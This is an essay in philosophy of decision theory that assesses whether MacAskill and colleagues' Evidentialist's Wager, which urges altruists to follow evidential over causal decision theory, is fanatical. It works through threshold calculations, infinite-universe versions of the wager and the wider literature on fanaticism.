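# The fanaticism objection to the Evidentialist's Wager

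## How the Evidentialist's Wager works

Much of decision theory, the study of rational choice, concerns a dispute between two theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act causes that outcome. The difference usually doesn't affect which act you should choose, because an act that causes something good is also evidence of it. The theories diverge when an act is evidence of something good that it doesn't cause.

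The Evidentialist's Wager is an argument about how to act when you are unsure whether evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist in this position should typically do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. Their reasoning is roughly that the universe probably contains a great many people who reason as she does. If EDT is correct, her choice matters as evidence about what all of them do, which makes the stakes much higher than if CDT is correct.

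### Moral Newcomb

The argument starts from a moral version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into the literature in 1969. There are two boxes in front of you. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds either ten doses or nothing. You can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already made a prediction about your choice. If she predicted that you would take only box B, she put ten doses in it. If she predicted that you would take both, she left it empty. Each dose saves a life, so the possible results are these:

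| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

The argument for two-boxing is that the doses are already in box B or they aren't, and either way you save one more person by taking both boxes. The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box almost always find ten doses, while people who two-box almost always end up with one.

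Both theories are versions of the rule that you should maximise expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the act with the highest total. They differ over which probability belongs in the sum. For EDT it is the ordinary conditional probability, that is, how probable the outcome is on the assumption that you perform the act. The evidential expected value of an act *A* with possible outcomes $O_1, \dots, O_n$ is

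$$EEV(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(O_i \mid A)\,V(O_i)$$

where *V* gives the value of each outcome. For CDT it is the probability that the outcome would occur if you were to perform the act:

$$CEV(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \Rightarrow O_i)\,V(O_i)$$

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both use probabilities that depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that in CDT this dependence is causal rather than merely evidential.

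Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable. On EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. For CDT, let *q* be your credence (your degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that box B is full. Your choice can't change the contents, so *q* is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 10*q* lives and two-boxing is worth 11*q* + (1 − *q*) = 10*q* + 1 lives, so two-boxing is better by one life whatever *q* is.

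The stakes for each theory are the difference in expected value between the options, as that theory calculates it. Here they are 8.8 lives on EDT and 1 life on CDT, so more is at stake on EDT even before we consider any other people.

### The three premises

MacAskill and colleagues need three claims, one of which is that you should have some credence in EDT. They argue that although most specialists favour CDT, enough intelligent and well-informed people favour EDT that nobody should be nearly certain EDT is wrong. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of a large poll of academic philosophers, gives an idea of the split. Among 1,071 philosophers with a view on Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Among the 48 who specialised in decision theory, 73% favoured two and 21% favoured one.

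The share of specialists who one-box doesn't translate directly into a credence in EDT, and not every one-boxer is an evidentialist. Some follow functional decision theory, which supports one-boxing on different grounds. This matters less than it might, because the wager works equally well for any non-causal theory that is sensitive to correlations between people's choices. There is also some reason to discount one-boxing's appeal to people outside philosophy. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that most participants one-boxed in a first study, but most two-boxed in a second, which had better controls for the belief that a choice might affect the past. Still, the wager needs only a small credence in EDT, and it is hard to conclude that yours should be far below 1% when a fifth of the specialists one-box.

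The next premise concerns correlated agents, people whose choices become more probable, on your evidence, when you make the same choice. An exact duplicate of you is the extreme case, but anyone who thinks about such problems in a similar way is correlated with you to some degree. Suppose *N* other people face their own copies of Moral Newcomb, and your one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by *d*. On EDT, each of them adds 8.8 × *d* lives to the case for one-boxing, so the stakes rise from 8.8 to 8.8 × (1 + *Nd*). On CDT, the stakes stay the same because you have no causal influence on these people, so the lives they save count equally toward both of your options and cancel out.

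This step requires altruism. A purely selfish chooser could accept the claims about correlation and still be indifferent to it, because cures that strangers find in distant boxes have no value for her. The stakes multiply fully only for someone who values a life saved elsewhere as much as a life saved here.

The last premise is that you should hedge, which means that a less probable theory may determine what you should do when much more is at stake if it is correct. The argument depends most on this premise.

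### Why hedge between decision theories?

MacAskill and colleagues give several cases that challenge the view that there is no reason to hedge between CDT and EDT. On this view, you ought to follow whichever theory of rational choice is correct, and your uncertainty about which one that is makes no difference.

In *Empty Box*, box A is certain to be empty and box B may hold $1 million, which a 99% reliable predictor put there if and only if she expected you to take box B alone. Taking box A as well doesn't change your payoff, so CDT is indifferent. On EDT, one-boxing is worth $0.99 million and two-boxing $0.01 million. Suppose you are 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT. You should, it seems obvious, one-box, because you lose nothing if CDT is right and are better off by $0.98 million in expectation if EDT is right. But if CDT is correct, and you ought only to do what the correct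 theory recommends, then there is no sense in which you ought to one-box. The claim that you should one-box makes sense only if some kind of "ought" also depends on theories you merely suspect might be true.

The other case adds a book to Moral Newcomb. It has arrived by time machine from the year 10,000, when our descendants have found the correct decision theory and arguments for it that convince everyone who reads them. Reading the book costs $5, and you will forget its contents right after you choose, so the only benefit is a better decision. With lives at stake, refusing to pay seems reckless. Yet buying the book and then one-boxing is $5 worse on EDT than just one-boxing, and buying it and then two-boxing is $5 worse on CDT than just two-boxing. Someone who thinks you ought only to do what the correct theory recommends therefore has to say that you should keep your $5 and guess.

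I̶n̶t̶u̶i̶t̶i̶o̶n̶s̶ about these cases are strong, but they establish less than the wager requires.

As MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge, both cases show only that some notion of "ought" depends on your uncertainty. They don't show that you should follow a less probable theory when its stakes are higher. For that, the paper relies on two cases from *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016). In the first, the opaque box holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people feel that you should leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses for certain, and the opaque box holds another million plus a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take it alone. If the predictor never errs, one-boxing is better by only a stick of gum on EDT, but worse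 by a million lives on CDT. Here most people feel that you should take both boxes. A person who hedges between the theories gives both answers, which neither theory does alone.

MacAskill's earlier paper used hedging to generate new arguments for causal decision theory, so hedging does not inherently favour EDT. It favours EDT in the wager because of the correlated agents.

Hedging faces serious difficulties, which the paper doesn't claim to solve. If you are unsure which decision theory is correct, you should presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. One rival to hedging, My Favourite Theory, is the rule that you should follow whichever theory you find most probable. To weigh hedging against this rule, you need a theory at a third level, then a fourth, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues assume that some solution exists, and argue that if you ought to hedge, you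 should generally do what EDT recommends.

### One value function for both theories

To say that more is at stake on one theory than on another, you need a common scale. Finding one is a notorious problem in ethics, known as intertheoretic comparison. Suppose you are torn between a theory on which you should push one man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley, and a theory on which pushing him is forbidden. Neither theory includes a way to measure how bad the forbidden killing is in the units of the first theory, which counts lives.

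EDT and CDT look much easier to compare. The two formulas above differ only in their probabilities. Neither theory specifies how good it is to save a life; you supply the values and use the theory to turn them into a choice. So MacAskill and colleagues require both theories to use the same value function, $V_{EDT}=V_{CDT}$. This is close to trivial for an altruist who takes her values from an ethical theory, since she has one set of values and is unsure only about how to act on them. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the theories can also share a value function if an agent's values are constructed from her preferences. For this they use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that is general enough to cover both theories.

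One worry is that this way of comparing stakes unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises when comparing total utilitarianism, on which you should maximise the sum of welfare, with average utilitarianism, on which you should maximise welfare per person. If you set their stakes equal in a world with one inhabitant, then in a world with *n* inhabitants an extra unit of welfare for everyone counts *n* times as much on the total view, and the average view almost never affects the decision. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that way of setting the scale. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their own scale does allow CDT to have the higher stakes, for instance if your only correlated agent is an evil twin whose matching choice undoes part of the good you do.

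That reply shows that the scale doesn't guarantee that EDT wins, but it is less reassuring in practice, because the paper also contends that such cases are rare. But adjusting the scale to shrink the stakes on EDT would mean saying that a life saved is worth less if EDT is true, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that.

### The numbers

Once the theories share a common scale, the simplest way to hedge is to maximise meta expected value. An option's meta expected value is the sum of its expected values under each theory, each weighted by your credence in that theory.

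$$MEV(A)=P(EDT)\cdot EEV(A)+P(CDT)\cdot CEV(A)$$

Suppose you have 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, and ignore for now any agents whose decisions are correlated with yours. The case for one-boxing is worth 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and the case for two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives, so two-boxing wins. For one-boxing to win at these stakes, your credence in EDT would have to be a little over 10%. At 1% credence, the stakes on EDT would have to be more than 99 lives, which is 11.25 times the current 8.8.

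Suppose there are also people who are only faintly correlated with you, so that your one-boxing makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to one-box. Each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT, so raising the stakes from 8.8 to 99 takes 90.2 ÷ 0.088 = 1,025 of them. At exactly 1,025 the two options tie, and one more person makes one-boxing the better option.

MacAskill and colleagues take their estimates of the future population from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Bostrom's larger estimates are 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life in the accessible universe, and 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective experience if future minds run mainly on computer hardware. Even on the smallest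 figure, the wager needs only about one future person in ten trillion to face a similar problem and make a choice faintly correlated with yours.

These are estimates of how many people could live, and nobody knows how many of them will face anything like Newcomb's problem. MacAskill and colleagues call this a thorny empirical matter, though they regard their numbers as conservative. They also assume that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones, who tend to do the opposite of what you do. Given those assumptions, a margin of thirteen orders of magnitude leaves room for a lot of doubt about the details. The reasoning isn't specific to boxes and cures, so they extend the conclusion to altruistic choices in general where EDT and CDT disagree.

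Applying the argument to very different credences deserves more suspicion than it gets. The paper's hedging premise applies when your credences in the two theories "aren't very different", so it doesn't cover credences of 1% and 99%. At those odds, the argument relies on the meta expected value rule, which has no such restriction, so a large enough increase in stakes can make up for any shortfall in credence.

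### Fanaticism

In ordinary choices under risk, philosophers call this feature fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) introduces it with a case called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets against malaria, and your money would certainly prevent one death. The other funds speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research would succeed only because of your donation, allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist.

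If you rank options by expected value, and value grows without limit as good lives are added, you should fund the research. This would be true even if the chance of success were 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and the bednets were certain to save a billion people instead of one.

The problem arises even when all the values are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability *ε* above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, however large, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance *ε* of getting *V* (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting *v* for certain. Expected value reasoning implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because *ε* × *V* exceeds *v* when *V* is greater than *v* ÷ *ε*. Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, but he agrees that it is deeply counterintuitive.

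In the Evidentialist's Wager, the tiny probability is the altruist's credence in EDT, and the enormous value comes from the large number of correlated agents. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how distant agents might cooperate through such correlations, mentions that there may be a wager of this kind given any nonzero credence in EDT. The objection is that, with enough correlated agents, an altruist would have to give up a guaranteed benefit because of a theory she almost certainly rejects. If it is fanatical to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast payoff, then letting a tiny credence in EDT override CDT seems just as fanatical.

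## The case that the wager is fanatical, and what its authors concede

Whether the wager is fanatical depends on how small a credence in EDT is enough for it to work. Nobody thinks it fanatical to take a 10% chance seriously. Doing the same for a chance of one in a trillion is more questionable, and it would be stranger still if any chance above zero were enough. The wager can take each of these forms, depending on your credence in EDT and whether the universe is finite.

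### How small can the credence be?

Let *p* be your credence in EDT, and let the rest of your credence go to CDT. Suppose *N* other people face Moral Newcomb, and your one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by *c* (the *d* of the earlier example). With a 99% reliable predictor, the stakes are 8.8 × (1 + *Nc*) lives on EDT and one life on CDT. One-boxing therefore has the higher meta expected value when

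$$p\cdot 8.8\,(1+Nc) > 1-p$$

Solving for *N* gives the number of correlated agents that the wager needs:

$$N>\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1-p}{8.8\,p}-1\right)$$

MacAskill and colleagues work out only the case where *p* is 1% and *c* is 0.01. The table below applies their arithmetic to other credences, with *c* still at 0.01. The last column compares each result with 10<sup>16</sup>, Bostrom's smallest estimate of how many people could live in the future.

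| Credence in EDT | Correlated agents needed | As a share of 10<sup>16</sup> people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1 in 3 quadrillion |
| 1% | 1,025 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| One in a million | 11 million | 1 in 880 million |
| One in a trillion | 11 trillion | 1 in 880 |

In the top two rows, the wager is plain hedging. People routinely insure against losses less likely than 1%, and nobody accuses them of fanaticism. The bottom two rows look very different because the credences in EDT are so small. One in a million is about the chance of twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, and one in a trillion is about the chance of forty. Yet the same formula applies at every credence. From 1% downward, each time the credence falls by a factor of ten, the wager needs roughly ten times as many correlated agents. If all 10<sup>16</sup> people faced Moral Newcomb, the wager would work for any credence above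 about one in 880 trillion.

A tiny credence isn't enough to make a choice fanatical, though. In *Empty Box*, you lose nothing by leaving the empty box if CDT is correct, so even a credence of one in a million in EDT seems a good enough reason to leave it. Much the same goes for leaving a stick of gum to get evidence that a million people will live. At a credence of one in a million, leaving the gum is worth about one life in expectation, and you lose only the gum. The objection works only in cases where you give up something that matters.

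Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose your own box A holds *K* doses instead of one. Everyone else faces the ordinary problem, and your choice still shifts each of theirs by *c*. If CDT is correct, one-boxing costs *K* lives. If EDT is correct, one-boxing is better by 9.8 − *K* lives from your own boxes (which is a loss once *K* exceeds 9.8), plus 8.8*Nc* lives from everyone else's. Weighting these by your credences, you should one-box whenever

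$$K < p\,(9.8+8.8\,Nc)$$

With *p* at one in a million, *c* at 0.01 and *N* at 10<sup>16</sup>, the right-hand side is about 880 million. So an altruist who is 99.9999% confident in CDT should leave behind a box that would certainly save more than 800 million people, even though leaving it helps nobody according to CDT. If only one in a thousand of those future people face the problem, she should still leave behind more than 800,000 doses.

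The wager already depends on correlations between people in different situations, since its conclusion covers altruistic choices in general. Any doubt that a choice about 800 million doses would correlate with choices about one dose would therefore also count against the wager.

A tiny probability can also enter through the size of the population. The stakes on EDT depend on the expected number of correlated agents, so a small chance of a vast number counts the same as a moderate number for certain. At 1% credence in EDT, a chance of about one in ten trillion that 10<sup>16</sup> people face the problem is enough for the wager to succeed, even if you are otherwise sure that nobody else does. The credence in EDT is ordinary here, and the fanaticism comes from maximising expected value. Someone who was certain of EDT would face the same difficulty.

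### What expert disagreement can show

The bottom rows of the table would matter less if nobody could reasonably have a credence in EDT as low as one in a million. The best evidence on this is still the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which two-boxing had a modest lead among philosophers as a whole. But that result excludes the 714 of 1,785 respondents who, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

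The gap between specialists and everyone else is wide. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that among respondents who picked a side, 22.7% of decision theorists favoured one-boxing, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers. There is little sign of the dispute resolving. In comparable departments, support for one-boxing went from 21.3% in 2009 to 20.1% in 2020, and support for two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. (These percentages are of all respondents, including those who skipped the question.)

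Such a lasting disagreement counts against being nearly certain that EDT is wrong, but it doesn't settle what your credence should be. Bourget and Chalmers decline to present their results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it. They also say they can't tell from their data whether working in a field changes people's views or whether people choose a field because of views they already have. In philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and few atheists would revise their credence in God to 78% on learning this. Decision theorists may favour two-boxing because they understand the arguments better, or because the field attracts people who already find causal reasoning natural.

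Still, you can discount the survey heavily and have a credence in EDT far above one in a million. If you think the specialists' 22.7% overstates the probability of EDT by a factor of a hundred, your credence is 0.227%, and the wager needs just under 4,900 correlated agents. To reach one in a million, you would have to discount the specialists' figure by a factor of more than 200,000.

I think this largely protects the wager as practical advice to people who have ordinary credences. It doesn't protect the rule behind it.̶

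A rule for acting under uncertainty should also give sensible advice to someone whose credence in EDT really is one in a million. She may be wrong to be so confident in CDT, but that doesn't make it sensible for her to leave behind 800 million doses.

### An infinite universe

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and that every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely many times. If so, infinitely many exact copies of you face the same boxes. Infinite totals are hard to compare, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of EDT. Your copies save infinitely many people whether they all one-box or all two-box. In standard cardinal arithmetic the two totals are equal, so even a committed evidentialist seems to have no reason to one-box.

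To get around this, MacAskill and colleagues use *Expected Catching Up*, a principle that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius adapted from work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. It compares acts within a region of space and time that is centred on you and grows without limit. At any given size of the region, each act has a finite expected value. Act *A* is better than act *B* if *A* has the higher expected value at every size beyond some point.

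As the region grows, it includes more correlated agents, and the stakes on EDT grow without limit, assuming that the surplus of correlated over anti-correlated agents keeps growing too. The stakes on CDT stay at one life. For any *p* above zero, the threshold formula gives a finite number of agents, and every sufficiently large region contains at least that many. One-boxing has the higher meta expected value in all of those regions, so it is the better act according to Expected Catching Up. This is true even if your credence in EDT is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, although the region must then be larger before one-boxing has the higher value.

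Changing the exchange rate between the theories makes no difference. Suppose a life counts *k* times as much on CDT as on EDT. The threshold becomes

$$N>\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{(1-p)\,k}{8.8\,p}-1\right)$$

which is finite for any finite *k*. Even if *k* is a trillion, some region contains enough correlated agents.

The argument doesn't depend on the meta expected value rule either. According to MacAskill and colleagues, it works for any non-zero credence in EDT and any view about how much greater the stakes must be to justify hedging at that credence. This assumes that, for every credence, some finite difference in stakes is great enough. Opponents of fanaticism will deny this, since they think some probabilities are too small for any finite payoff to make up for them. The infinite version of the wager therefore extends fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, from ordinary probabilities to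 credences in decision theories.

Expected Catching Up also has a serious problem, which the paper acknowledges. It conflicts with *Pareto*, the principle that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good, and it is better if anyone is better off. Suppose we move people around within each possible world, without changing who exists or how well off anyone is, so that those whom anti-correlated agents save are closer to you than those whom correlated agents save. Expected Catching Up now favours two-boxing, because the growing regions reach the beneficiaries of the anti-correlated agents first. But Pareto implies that each rearranged world is exactly as good as the original, so the rearrangement shouldn't have changed which act is better.

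Keeping Pareto also has a drawback. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that, together with some other very plausible assumptions, it implies widespread incomparability, meaning that for many pairs of infinite worlds, neither is better and they aren't equally good. So MacAskill and colleagues argue only that if you want to avoid widespread incomparability, you will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

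One such view represents infinite value with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers so that some infinite totals are larger than others. It is just as fanatical, because an infinite stake multiplied by any ordinary probability above zero is still infinite. Another view gives less weight to lives the farther away they are. That could make the stakes on EDT finite again, so EDT would be outweighed if your credence in it were low enough. But it is hard to believe that a life matters less because it is far from you.

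Accepting incomparability would block this version of the wager, and it may leave CDT's verdict intact. On CDT, you hold fixed everything you can't affect, so taking both boxes saves one more person and leaves everyone else as they were. Pareto therefore favours it. On EDT, your choice is evidence about infinitely many people. Some of them do better if you one-box and others do worse, so Pareto can't rank the outcomes.

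### Does the scale favour EDT?

"The Evidentialist's Wager" also discusses a related complaint, that using one value function for both theories "stacks the deck" in favour of EDT. Equating the stakes of total and average utilitarianism in a one-person world favours the total view in much the same way. In a world of a billion people, a credence of one in a million in the total view would then be enough to outweigh the average view.

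MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case called *Evil Twin*. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds $20,000 for the same charity if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only box B. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, and his choice always matches yours. He gives to an anti-charity, and each dollar it receives cancels out a dollar given to your charity.

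On CDT, the twin makes no difference, and two-boxing is better by $10,000. On EDT, counting only your own boxes, one-boxing is better by $19,800 − $10,200 = $9,600. But if you one-box, so does your twin, which gives the anti-charity an extra $4,800 in expectation. One-boxing is therefore better by only $4,800 on EDT, so you would need a credence in EDT of more than about 68% to favour it.

The numbers in this example are a little awkward, because CDT has the higher stakes even without the twin ($10,000 against $9,600). The case does show that CDT can win on this scale, but it relies on having few twins. With two twins, EDT is indifferent. With five, EDT favours two-boxing by $14,400, so it has the higher stakes, but both theories now recommend two-boxing.

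The fanaticism objection would stand even if CDT won much more often, because it concerns how little credence a theory can have and still decide what you do. The deck-stacking objection concerns whether the scale is biased toward one theory. The same rule could be impartial between the theories and no less fanatical, since it would let a one-in-a-million credence in CDT override near certainty in EDT if the stakes on CDT were a billion times higher.

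### What the authors concede

The manuscript of "The Evidentialist's Wager" contains no explicit reply to the charge of fanaticism, so what its authors would concede has to be inferred from the limits they place on their argument.

The most relevant limit is that the hedging premise applies only to credences that "aren't very different". MacAskill and colleagues use this wording in the abstract of their 2019 working paper, and almost the same phrase in their journal abstract. Taken at face value, the premise doesn't support acting on a credence of one in a million. But they don't say how different is too different, and the restriction doesn't fit with their treatment of the infinite case, where any non-zero credence is enough. They can appeal to the restriction to avoid fanaticism, but then they need another justification for the infinite version.

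Their evidence for hedging also comes from less extreme cases. The credences in *Empty Box* are 90% and 10%. They also mention their own study, in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake on EDT. This suggests that people hedge, but not that they would do so however low their credence in EDT.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" also calls it "an open question" whether you ought to hedge at all, both because of the regress of higher-order theories and because it isn't clear what kind of "ought" this would be. In ethics, a common answer is that the correct moral theory determines what you morally ought to do, while your uncertainty between moral theories affects what you rationally ought to do. That answer doesn't carry over easily to decision theory, because what you ought to do according to the correct decision theory is already a matter of rationality.

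For these reasons, MacAskill and colleagues officially defend a conditional thesis, that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends. A critic can accept this but argue that if hedging leads to fanaticism, and fanaticism is unacceptable, then you shouldn't hedge, at least not without some limit. The thesis would still hold, but it would no longer give anyone a reason to follow EDT. The paper's last line concludes that altruists "should mostly follow EDT", which is a stronger claim than these concessions allow.

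"The Evidentialist's Wager" suggests a partial solution to the puzzle about "ought", which is to treat utilitarianism combined with EDT and utilitarianism combined with CDT as two different moral theories. Uncertainty between them would then be a kind of moral uncertainty, and the usual distinction between moral and rational "oughts" would apply. The wager would also inherit whatever problems hedging has in ethics, where fanaticism is already a familiar objection.

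## The defence: fanaticism is a general problem of acting under uncertainty

Defenders of the wager can reply that other views about acting under uncertainty are fanatical too. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is fanatical about ordinary risks, whatever she thinks about Newcomb's problem. The most prominent rule for handling moral uncertainty is also fanatical. If the wager goes wrong only where these other views do, fanaticism is no special reason to reject it.

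### The same problem in ethics

The rule for moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, according to a moral theory. MEC applies the meta expected value rule to moral theories, weighting each theory's valuation of an option by your credence in that theory.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives the example of someone who could lie to avoid a moment of awkwardness. She has a credence of one third in Kantian deontology and two thirds in classical utilitarianism. Under Kantian deontology, telling the truth has a choiceworthiness of 10 and lying has −100. Under utilitarianism, telling the truth has 1 and lying has 2. The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is therefore 4 and that of lying is −32, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks it more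 likely that she ought to lie.

That seems sensible, but the same arithmetic applies however small the credence. Suppose you are 99.999% confident in a moderate theory that values option A at 10 and option B at 5. Your remaining 0.001% credence is in a theory that values A at 5 and B at a million. A's expected choiceworthiness is about 10 and B's is about 15, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness means choosing B.

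MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the most systematic statement of MEC, that the best solution to fanaticism about empirical risks will probably also be the best solution for moral uncertainty, so fanaticism is "not a distinctive problem for moral uncertainty". Baker quotes this passage, which concerns theories with infinite stakes, but takes them to mean the same about finite ones.

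The claim that fanaticism isn't a distinctive problem applies equally to uncertainty about decision theories, because a tiny credence in EDT enters the meta expected value formula just as a tiny probability enters an ordinary expected value.

The claim that a solution will carry over is less secure. A solution to fanaticism about empirical risks would be a rule for treating risk. Either EDT or CDT could adopt it, since they disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how much risk to take. But someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably be unsure about the rule for risk as well. The reply also doesn't show that fanaticism is acceptable. If the best solution implies that you should turn down Dyson's Wager, then you should probably also turn down the Evidentialist's Wager when your credence in EDT is tiny.

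### The cost of rejecting fanaticism

The defence relies on fanaticism being hard to avoid, as Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue it is in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They show that every theory of the value of risky options must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is essentially what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. A timid theory implies that, in some cases, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

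The main example is a series of trades. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further trade also multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but it has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

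If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, even though choosing it is reckless. To avoid this conclusion, you have to either refuse a trade that looks excellent or deny that a long series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Refusing one of the trades has odd consequences. The natural reason to refuse is that extra value counts for less when there is already a lot of it. But then how much it matters to help people today can depend on how well things went in distant galaxies. The same reasoning can also bring back bets on very unlikely outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. A timid theory may rank an act that helps a few people if the past was horrible above one that helps everyone if it wasn't, because the world has room for improvement only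 if the past was horrible.

Recklessness is no easier to accept, because with a few weak assumptions it implies that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas don't say which of the three we should accept.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, and his "Indology Objection" is meant to show that rejecting it is worse. Suppose fanaticism is false because a one-in-a-million chance of saving many people, however many, is never better than saving one person for certain.

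1. The total value of the world includes everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley. You can't affect any of this, and you know little about it. Suppose your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, and there is an even chance that the true value is more than a million lives away from your central estimate.
2. Now consider how likely the world's total value is to reach any given level. With so much uncertainty, saving one person for certain hardly changes this probability. If the number of people at stake is large enough, the gamble is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach some.
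3. By a principle called stochastic dominance, an option with that advantage is better. So you should now prefer the gamble.
4. Suppose you could spend years finding out exactly how much value there was in the Indus Valley. You would then be adding a known, fixed amount to both options, which shouldn't affect which is better. So whatever you learned, you would conclude that the gamble isn't better after all.

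If you reject fanaticism, you have to prefer the gamble now even though you know any possible discovery would make you withdraw that preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

However, *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the premises of this argument are inconsistent. The argument relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Fanaticism violates this principle because it implies that some lottery is better than every one of its possible prizes. Suppose two such lotteries are independent and identical, except that one has slightly larger prizes. The lottery with larger prizes is better by stochastic dominance. But whichever prize you learn it paid, it is no better than the other lottery, whose result you don't yet know.

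Russell finds a similar problem in Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. The general principle behind it is that events you can't affect never change which option is better. This principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Restricted versions of both principles still support fanaticism, and Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The devil's trades rely on neither principle, so the choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity remains.

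In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues against the opposite view, that rationality requires you to prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, however much is at stake. Suppose you always prefer saving one extra life for certain to a one-in-a-million shift in probability. Imagine a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, each of which saves 1,000,001 people. You may add one life to every ticket if you take 1,000,001 lives off a single ticket. You consider this an improvement, so you accept, and you do the same for each of the other tickets in turn. At the end, every ticket saves exactly 1,000,000 people, so the result is certain to be one life worse than at the start, even though you considered each of the million changes an improvement.

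To avoid this, you would have to accept circular preferences or reject a principle that is even harder to deny, such as that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality permits incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. This intermediate view would weaken the wager considerably, because an altruist with a tiny credence in EDT might have no settled preference between one-boxing and two-boxing, and the wager couldn't show that she ought to one-box.

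### Baker's rejoinder

These arguments support the claim that fanaticism is a problem for everyone. Baker replies that it is a worse problem for MEC, because the solutions available for ordinary risks don't work for moral uncertainty.

Putting an upper limit on value may not solve the problem, because a theory without a limit can still dominate the calculation as long as you have some credence in it. On total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life is worth as much as the last, so there is no limit. You might argue that all rational people have bounded utilities and that moral theories must therefore be bounded too, but you would have to be certain of this, and Baker thinks nobody can be.

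Another solution is risk aversion. On the philosopher Lara Buchak's account, a risk-averse person adjusts the probabilities to give good outcomes less weight. But a high-stakes theory still dominates if its adjusted probability is above zero and its stakes are high enough. Adjusting small probabilities to zero avoids this, but faces the usual objections to ignoring them.

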